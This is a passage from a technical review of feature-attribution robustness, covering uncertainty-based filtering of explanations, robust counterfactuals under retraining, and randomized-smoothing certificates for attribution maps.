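The adversarial tests ran three attacks, on the neural network only. PGD and BIM, a similar method without the random start, were each run at four strengths. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change that alters the prediction, and was run at three settings. The correlations were again clearly negative, though somewhat weaker for LIME.

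With only three or four strengths, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation below −0.6 one time in six. The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because the results agree across data sets and explainers. Mikriukov and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of low, medium and high uncertainty on attacked inputs.

All three attacks also aim at the prediction. An attack that pushes an input towards another class probably takes it through a region where the dropout passes disagree, which would raise the uncertainty even if the explanation stayed the same. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks kept the prediction and changed only the map, and nobody has shown that they raise the uncertainty. An attacker who also lowers the reported uncertainty, as Feng and colleagues did with Bayesian neural networks, could get a manipulated explanation past the check. An attacker who wanted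 to hide an explanation could instead raise the uncertainty so that the check rejects it.

### Withholding uncertain explanations

One use of the uncertainty is to skip the explanation when it is above a threshold. If an uncertainty estimate takes $m$ model evaluations, an explanation takes $d$, and the program withholds a share $\nu$ of the explanations, the cost relative to explaining everything is

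$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu).$$

With 50 dropout passes, 5,000 LIME evaluations and 30% of explanations withheld, $q=0.01+0.70=0.71$. Withholding 30% at random would give $q=0.70$, so the method is worthwhile only if it picks the right explanations to withhold.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested this with random forests and SHAP on 500 inputs per data set, at ten noise strengths. They called an explanation stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The table shows the results of withholding the most uncertain 30%. The first and last columns are calculated from their precision and recall figures. The last column gives the share of stable explanations that even a perfect selection would have to withhold.

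| Data set | Stable, all explanations | Stable, those kept | Stable explanations lost | Minimum possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 69% | 25% | 0% |
| Beans | 81% | 99% | 15% | 14% |
| Rice | 88% | 99.8% | 20% | 20% |

The selection was almost perfect for beans and rice, but on wine it was only slightly better than selecting at random, which would lose 30%. It may have succeeded partly by recognising the noisier copies, because this test pooled all ten noise strengths and measured the uncertainty after adding the noise.

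Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weak result on wine to uncertainty that varies little between inputs. The standard deviation of the uncertainty was half its mean on wine and about one and a half times its mean on beans and rice. They suggest that subjective quality ratings make the model similarly unsure about every wine. A user can calculate this ratio before computing any explanations.

Results were worse for the neural network explained by LIME, the pairing in the computation example. Withholding 30% raised the average $\tau$ from 0.635 to 0.669 on beans and from 0.751 to 0.787 on rice. On wine, withholding 30% lowered $\tau$ from 0.747 to 0.729, and withholding 70% lowered it to 0.722. Mikriukov and colleagues describe the wine figures as nearly constant, but the drop contradicts the paper's statement that filtering does not degrade quality. The method therefore worked best with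 random forests, which a fast version of SHAP can already explain with little computation, and less well where it would save a lot of computation.

Withholding explanations also has a drawback that the formula omits. It would leave out the people for whom the model's predictions are most uncertain. A lender that must give reasons for a refusal cannot use this option.

### Sending uncertain cases to a costlier explainer

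The other proposed use gives everyone an explanation but reserves the expensive method for uncertain cases. If the cheap explainer takes $c$ evaluations and the program sends a share $\nu$ of the inputs to the costly one, the cost relative to using the costly one throughout is

$$\frac{m}{d}+\nu+(1-\nu)\frac{c}{d} .$$

With $c=500$ and the other numbers as before, this is 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.38.

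Mikriukov and colleagues did not test whether the more compute-intensive explainer gives better explanations for the uncertain cases, and their results give reason to doubt that it does. The version of SHAP they used for random forests has no sampling noise, yet its explanations were still unstable when the forest's predictions were uncertain. Averaging explanations over nearby inputs might help, but they would then describe a neighbourhood instead of a single case.

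Extra computation has a clearer benefit when the errors come from a fast explainer. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) studies amortized explainers, which are models trained to predict another method's attributions in a single pass. It uses two signals to flag explanations likely to be poor. The first is the variance of the attributions across amortized explainers trained from different random seeds, averaged over the features. The second is the output of a model trained to predict the explainer's error. Neither depends on how certain the original model is about its prediction.

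Where the signal is high, the method computes a slower sampled explanation and blends it with the amortized one, using weights chosen to minimise the error on held-out data. In one example, the amortized explainer missed the words "not amazing" in a negative restaurant review. The blend recovered them and reduced the average squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. Users can apply this check to detect when the amortized explainer has failed to reproduce SHAP, whereas epistemic uncertainty can help them identify inputs on which SHAP itself is unstable.

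### Whether uncertain explanations are less faithful

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They replaced up to five of SHAP's top-ranked features with their median values and measured the squared change in the log-odds of the prediction. The change was much larger for low-uncertainty inputs, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations for those inputs are more faithful.

But as with the insertion scores on shifted images, the result depends on both the explanation and the model's confidence. If the log-odds of default are $5a+2b$ and both medians are zero, removing the debt gives a squared change of 25 for an applicant with $a=b=1$ but only 1 for an applicant with $a=b=0.2$, even if both explanations are correct. Predictions near the decision boundary have small log-odds, and ensemble members tend to disagree about them, so low-uncertainty inputs would probably score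 better even if every explanation were right. Also removing the lowest-ranked features from the same inputs would have made the comparison fairer.

Another test added columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the models and measured how much attribution fell on the original features. For uncertain predictions, more of the attribution fell on the random columns. If the retrained model uses those columns for uncertain inputs, SHAP's attributions are accurate and the result suggests a problem with the model.

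Evidence from language models is less favourable. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) found that high uncertainty does not necessarily mean an implausible explanation. For models exposed to noisy text during training, the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility could even be moderately positive. The paper also proposes the reverse check, in which a saliency map that changes easily can reveal that a model is unstable when its uncertainty is too low.

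### Choosing the type of explanation

Variance between ensemble members misses cases where the members agree that the outcome is uncertain. When all four trees put an applicant's risk at 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the explanation passes the check, although a slight change to the applicant could reverse the decision. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) therefore uses both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its method rejects the explanation if epistemic uncertainty is high. Otherwise, it gives a feature attribution if aleatoric uncertainty is low and a counterfactual explanation if aleatoric uncertainty is high. A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different prediction, such as the same applicant with less debt.

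One way to separate the two types uses entropy, $H$, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the ensemble members' class probabilities and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\text{epistemic}.$$

In both examples with four trees, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. When the trees disagree, 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic, so the rule rejects the explanation if its threshold is below 0.53. When all four trees predict 0.5, all the uncertainty is aleatoric and the applicant gets a counterfactual.

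The experiments used ten small data sets and a classifier that takes a vote among the seven nearest training examples. The counterfactual was the nearest training example from another class. When aleatoric uncertainty was also measured from seven neighbours, higher uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on every data set, with rank correlations between uncertainty and distance from −0.45 to −0.89. This is partly expected from the method, because if the seven neighbours have mixed labels, at least one belongs to another class, so a counterfactual must be close. With the entropy measure, calculated from a separate random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

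SHAP attributions were usually less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. With the neighbour-based measure, this held on seven of the ten data sets, and on nine after the researchers discarded the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. On a small wine data set, discarding those inputs changed the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability from −0.31 to 0.52. With the entropy measure, discarding them weakened the correlation on five data sets and strengthened it on four.

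The paper supports rejecting explanations mainly with two examples: a glass sample unlike anything in the training data, and a handwritten digit whose counterfactual made no sense. The paper does not measure how often the rejected explanations were worse than the accepted ones.

In regions where the classes mix, the rule favors a close counterfactual because an applicant can reach it more easily. But a small change to the model could put that counterfactual on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

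### Counterfactuals that survive retraining

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, particularly after a shift. An applicant who pays off a debt on the lender's advice may then find that the new model still refuses the loan. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, address this with a method called PSCE (Probabilistically Safe Counterfactual Explanations). It looks for a counterfactual $x'$ that satisfies two conditions under the posterior over the weights $w$:

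$$p(y'\mid x',\mathcal D)\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{w}\big[p(y'\mid x',w)\big]\le\epsilon ,$$

where $y'$ is the desired class. The first requires high average confidence, and the second requires the plausible networks to agree. In the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.05 and $\epsilon$ was 0.01. An average of 0.95 already limits the variance to 0.0475, so the second condition is about five times as strict.

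PSCE starts from the original input and adjusts it by gradient descent. Its objective penalizes inputs that miss the two conditions and rewards inputs that are assigned the desired class, stay close to the original and resemble the training data. PSCE measures the last two properties with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of the data.

The guarantee depends on how far retraining moves the posterior. Let $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new posterior from the old one, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. If $x'$ meets the first condition before retraining, then afterwards

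$$p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x')\ \ge\ 1-\delta-2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2} .$$

The proof treats the prediction as an average over weights. Retraining can change this average only by moving probability between weights, and Pinsker's inequality limits the amount moved to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For example, if $\delta=0.05$ and the divergence is 0.02, the probability of approval stays above 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. To keep it above 0.5, the divergence must be at most about 0.101.

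The bound is looser than necessary. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the amount of probability moved, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary and the limit on the divergence could be 0.405. A second theorem bounds the new variance by $\epsilon+6\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so with $\epsilon=0.01$ this bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 0.0032.

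Even the looser limit of 0.405 allows only small updates to a large network, because the divergence adds up over the weights. If the posterior treats 10,000 weights as independent and each one's mean moves by 1% of its standard deviation, the divergence is 10,000 × 0.01²/2 = 0.5, which is above the limit.

Duell and Fan tested the first bound on breast cancer data. They trained a BNN on 95% of the training data and added the rest in five steps of 1%, updating only the last layer with a very small learning rate. The divergence stayed below 0.0005, and the counterfactual's probability stayed between 0.997 and 1.000, above bounds of 0.969 to 0.983. The theorem guarantees that the probability stays above the bound, so the experiment is useful for showing when the bound is informative. They report that this requires small learning rates. A full retraining after a recession would change the model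 far more, and they leave data drift to future work.

They also compared PSCE with two Bayesian methods, BayesCF and a 2021 method by Schut and colleagues, and with ROAR, a non-Bayesian method designed to withstand model changes. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that reached the desired class under the current BNN.

| Data set | PSCE | BayesCF | Schut | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.4% |
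| Breast cancer | 86.8% | 78.4% | 84.8% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 98.2% | 67.6% | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| Spam | 96.0% | 100% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 99.8% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 88.0% |

On all five data sets, PSCE's counterfactuals were closer on average to real examples of the desired class. But on the breast cancer data, 13% failed before any retraining, so the guarantee did not cover them.

None of these comparisons shows that PSCE's counterfactuals survive retraining more often than the others. The "robustness ratio" in the results measures how much a counterfactual moves when the original input changes by 0.001 and the model stays fixed. The theorem covers any counterfactual with the required confidence, whichever method found it, and Schut and colleagues' method aimed for 95% confidence too.

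Once a lender has the new model, it can run the old counterfactual through it, which gives a more exact answer than any bound. The guarantee is more useful in advance, when the lender could promise to keep the divergence below the limit until applicants have had time to act, and to honour the old advice if it has to make a larger change.

The same argument applies to attributions. If a feature's score always lies between 0 and 1 for a fixed input and baseline, retraining can change its posterior average by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, or 0.1 for a divergence of 0.02. The bound does not limit how much the average can change when the input changes.

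## Randomized smoothing: certified bounds on how far an attribution can change

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack that changes the input by less than a calculated distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight version of this guarantee for predictions, and later researchers adapted the method to attribution maps.

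### A vote among noisy copies

The method makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer is the output of a new, smoothed classifier. If that answer has a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is more than half, then no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

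$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed output. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p=0.9$ it gives 1.28, so with $\sigma=0.25$ the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose votes fastest. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, where the share falls from $p$ to

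$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big).$$

A move of 0.32 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, a move of that size lowers a classifier's share from 0.9 to 0.5.

The program can't run infinitely many copies, so it estimates $p$ from a sample and puts a lower confidence limit on $p$ into the formula. It abstains if that limit is not above one half. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate.

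The remaining 99.9% is a probability over the random noise in the sample, not a Bayesian belief about the model, which is fixed and has no prior. A correct certificate covers every change within the radius, not just 99.9% of them.

Larger radii require more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct predictions for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% between those two settings.

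### How large a radius of 0.32 is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. The table shows how far an attacker could change each value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, before reaching the radius.

| Values changed equally | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 levels | 82 levels |
| 100 | 2.6 levels | 8.2 levels |
| 10,000 | 0.26 levels | 0.82 levels |
| All 150,528 | 0.07 levels | 0.21 levels |

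Image files store values as whole levels, so the smallest change to every value at once is one level each, which is larger than either radius covers. In Ghorbani and colleagues' tests, random changes of 8 levels disturbed the maps. On an image of this size, those changes would have a length of about 12.

### From an attribution map to labels

Attribution scores are continuous, so noisy copies rarely agree on one exactly and there is no majority to count. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by giving each pixel a label. A pixel gets a 1 if its score is in the top $K$ percent of the map and a 0 otherwise. They compute the map for each noisy copy and count the labels. The result for pixel $i$ is

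$$\bar h_i(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if pixel } i \text{ is in the top } K\% \text{ in more than a share } \tau \text{ of copies}\\0&\text{if it is outside the top } K\% \text{ in more than a share } \tau\\ \text{abstain}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every certified pixel has the same radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Their default settings, $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, give a radius of 0.10.

The earlier model that outputs the larger of two features is a simple test case. Its attribution ranks the larger feature on top. At (0.75, 0.25), with $\sigma=0.25$, the first feature stays larger in 92% of noisy copies. With $\tau=0.9$, the method certifies that feature's rank within a distance of 0.32, and the nearest input where the ranking reverses is 0.35 away. At (0.51, 0.49), the share is only 52%, so the method abstains, whereas BayesLIME's intervals had shrunk to zero width at that input.

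Abstention comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which certified models that label every pixel of a street scene. A certificate that had to cover every pixel would fail if a single one were unstable, so the method abstains on unstable pixels and certifies the others.

### How many votes a pixel needs

An image of this size has 50,176 pixels, and each needs its own statistical test. With a 0.1% error rate per test, about 50 pixels could receive false certificates. Fischer and colleagues therefore limit the chance of any false certificate anywhere in the image to 0.1%. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing this 0.1% by the number of pixels to set the threshold for each test. Holm's method, which they prefer, starts with the same threshold and loosens it each time a pixel passes its test.

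Correcting for multiple tests makes each pixel harder to certify. With 100 noisy copies and $\tau=0.75$, a pixel tested alone would need 89 matching votes, but after the Bonferroni correction it needs 96. Holm's method lowers this to 95 only once about 83% of the pixels have passed.

A pixel can therefore fail because its label is unstable or because there are too few copies to prove it is stable. For example, a pixel that is in the top $K$ percent in 90% of all possible noisy copies has only about a 2% chance of getting at least 96 votes out of 100, but it would almost certainly pass with 1,000 copies.

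Anani and colleagues used this procedure with 100 copies per image, so some of their abstentions are probably due to the small sample. At $\tau=0.95$, nothing passed for any method, because even a unanimous vote of 100 copies is not enough. If the true share is 0.95, all 100 votes match with a probability of 0.6%, which is above the permitted error. The radius of 0.32 calculated above, with $\tau=0.9$, would require at least 169 copies.

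### Twelve attribution methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Five use backpropagation, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. Another five, including Grad-CAM, weight the network's internal feature maps. The last two are occlusion and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and combines the resulting changes in the output into a map. The networks were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The team did not run LRP or the original CAM on ViT-B/16.

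When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the level of individual input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and LRP the second largest. The share was close to zero for the other backpropagation methods. Most methods did better when the researchers computed a coarse map at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged it. Larger radii reduced the share for most methods.

The share also counts pixels certified as unimportant, so a high share does not mean that a map is informative. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest shares. Their maps were almost constant grid patterns that barely depended on the image, so adding noise to it hardly changed them.

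To measure localisation, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and explained the prediction for one of them. The ordinary score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that photograph, and the certified score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall on it. Random maps score about 0.25 on both.

On ResNet-18, certification raised the scores of the backpropagation and feature-map methods at the input layer. Anani and colleagues suggest that certification filters out false evidence from the other three photographs. At the last layer, RISE improved, and the other methods scored about the same with and without certification.

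Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. The certified score ignores abstentions, so a method that certifies only 20 pixels, 18 of them on the right photograph, scores 0.90, while one that certifies 40,000, with 32,000 on the right photograph, scores 0.80. Plain gradients had some of the highest certified scores at the input layer while certifying almost nothing.

They measured faithfulness with a deletion test on the certified pixels. LRP and RISE caused the steepest drops in confidence at the input layer, and Grad-CAM the smallest. They did not run this test on the uncertified maps, so the results cannot show whether certification makes a map more or less faithful. The test also compares methods unevenly, because a method that certifies more pixels deletes more of the image at each step.

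At the last layer, even the uninformative grid patterns caused steep drops, probably because deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network wherever the grid falls.

Anani and colleagues conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation, though. RISE used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies of one image require 600,000 runs of the network.

### An attacker can still cause abstentions

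Fischer and colleagues prove that a certified pixel's majority label stays the same for every change within the radius. The proof does not support their stronger claim, repeated by Anani and colleagues, that the method will also never abstain on that pixel. If a pixel's true share is barely above 0.9, a tiny change can push it below 0.9, and a change of length 0.32 can lower it to 0.5. The pixel cannot switch from important to unimportant, but a user who runs the method on the altered image may see an abstention where the original had a certified label.

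To rule out abstentions as well, a pixel's true share must exceed the threshold by a margin. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.9$, a pixel with a true share of 0.97 is certain to stay above the threshold for input changes up to 0.15. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness in predictions, where an attacker can force frequent abstentions. Forcing abstentions would be enough for an attacker who only wants to hide an explanation.

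### Bounds on a whole map

Earlier certificates gave one number for the entire map. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* bounds how many of the top $K$ pixels can drop out. For $K=100$, if fewer than 70 of the original top 100 remain after an attack, a pixel that originally ranked below 130th must have overtaken one of the first 70. The certificate rules this out if the smoothed scores of the 70th and 130th pixels are far enough apart.

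The bound was useless for ordinary SmoothGrad. With the usual 50 noisy copies, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had to differ by 0.79 just to account for sampling error. The researchers obtained useful bounds by using 8,192 copies and converting each map to zeros and ones before averaging, much as Anani and colleagues do.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, keep the continuous scores. They average the attribution maps of points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. Let $h(x)$ be that average. Moving the image moves the ball, but points that lie in both the old ball and the new one contribute equally to both averages. Only the parts that do not overlap can change the map. From this they derive a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 if the maps point in the same direction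 and −1 if they are opposite:

$$T=\frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}} .$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible length of an attribution vector, $V_S$ is the volume of a ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls.

On ImageNet, the bound was between 0.26 and 0.30 for input changes of length 0.5. A similarity of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the bound allows the map to change almost completely. Unlike the pixel labels, the bound also doesn't show which parts of the map are safe.

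A more serious problem is that the formula treats the change as if it were at right angles to the original map, but a change that points backwards can reduce the similarity more. Take $f(x)=|x|$, whose gradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and let $r=1$. The smoothed gradient is −0.1 at $x=-0.1$ and 0.1 at $x=0.1$. These point in opposite directions, so their similarity is −1, but the formula guarantees at least 0.45.

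Even with the formula corrected, the guarantee would not hold for large images. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share almost none of their volume, so the argument no longer rules out a complete reversal. Wang and Kong attacked MNIST images 200,000 times at each setting and never got below the stated bound, but these attacks don't prove that the bound holds. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed a certified bound on the change in an attribution map as an open question.

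### What a certificate does not cover

All these guarantees apply to the smoothed explanation, not the original one. At (0.51, 0.49), the model that outputs the larger of its two features depends only on the first, and its gradient correctly shows this. The smoothed method abstains because it describes the whole neighbourhood around that point. If a user displays the original map next to a certificate for the smoothed one, the certificate does not cover the displayed map.

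Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that existing certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose "soft stability", a probabilistic guarantee that works with any attribution method, and report that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability.

Data shift usually changes an input by far more than the certified radius. Brightening every value in a photograph by one level is a change of length 1.5, and a new camera or an unfamiliar species produces a much larger one. The certificate also applies to only one input and one trained model, so it does not cover a retrained network.

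Certifying a model's prediction does not certify its explanation. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) show this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* with two models that differ only in the weight on one feature. Suppose a lender's first model computes the score $5a+2b$ and its second adds $10v$, where $v$ is zero for every applicant in the test data. The two models have the same accuracy and calibration on those data, but a gradient would reveal the extra weight. If nonzero values of $v$ become common after a shift, the second model's predictions change sharply. The paper includes certified robustness among the checks that cannot tell such models apart. That seems too broad, because smoothing adds noise to every feature, including $v$, and could expose the weight.

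A certificate also does not show that an input is clean. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a position paper on predictions, that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different output, whether or not the current output is right. An attacker who has already altered an image may have moved it into a region where the smoothed output is wrong but stable, and the program will certify that output. A manipulated attribution map can be certified in the same way.

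Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but warn of "security theater" if users take the word "guarantee" to mean that a system is safe. They expect that marketing such a guarantee as proof of resilience would make users complacent. Their point about marketing seems right, but it is a reason to state the radius clearly rather than to avoid calculating one.

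*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee closer to attack detection. For text classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of the words, it certifies that the explanation will include words an attacker has changed. The certified detection rate rises with the number of words the explanation reports and falls with the number the attacker may change.

### When stability conflicts with useful advice

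When someone wants a different decision, an explanation should point towards a change that would help them get it. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution recourse sensitive if it does this for everyone who has such a change available. They proved that, under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. A continuous attribution never jumps as the input changes, which is a minimal form of stability.

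One of their examples is a website that checks profile pictures for contrast. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's brightness, and let the contrast score be $f(x)=x^2$. A user wants to raise the score by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1.

Increasing $x$ by 1 raises the score by $2x+1$, which is enough if $x\ge-0.25$. Decreasing it by 1 raises the score by $1-2x$, which is enough if $x\le0.25$. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. Between these points either sign works, but zero does not, because it gives no direction. A continuous attribution must cross zero somewhere in between, so it fails to tell a person at that point which way to change $x$.

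For this model, SmoothGrad gives the attribution $2x$, which is continuous and fails only at $x=0$. Users at that point could make the background either lighter or darker, but an attribution of zero gives no direction. An attribution that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero would help everyone, yet it would score poorly on a stability test. The smoothed labels of Anani and colleagues avoid such jumps by abstaining, which leaves the same users without advice.

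The conflict does not arise when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The arrow from an input to the nearest acceptable one is then both continuous and useful. A linear classifier's acceptable inputs form a convex set, but adding one squared feature can make the set non-convex.

Where the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put useful advice first. They also suggest returning every direction that works. In the contrast example, anyone between −0.25 and 0.25 would receive both options, and a small change in $x$ would no longer reverse the advice.
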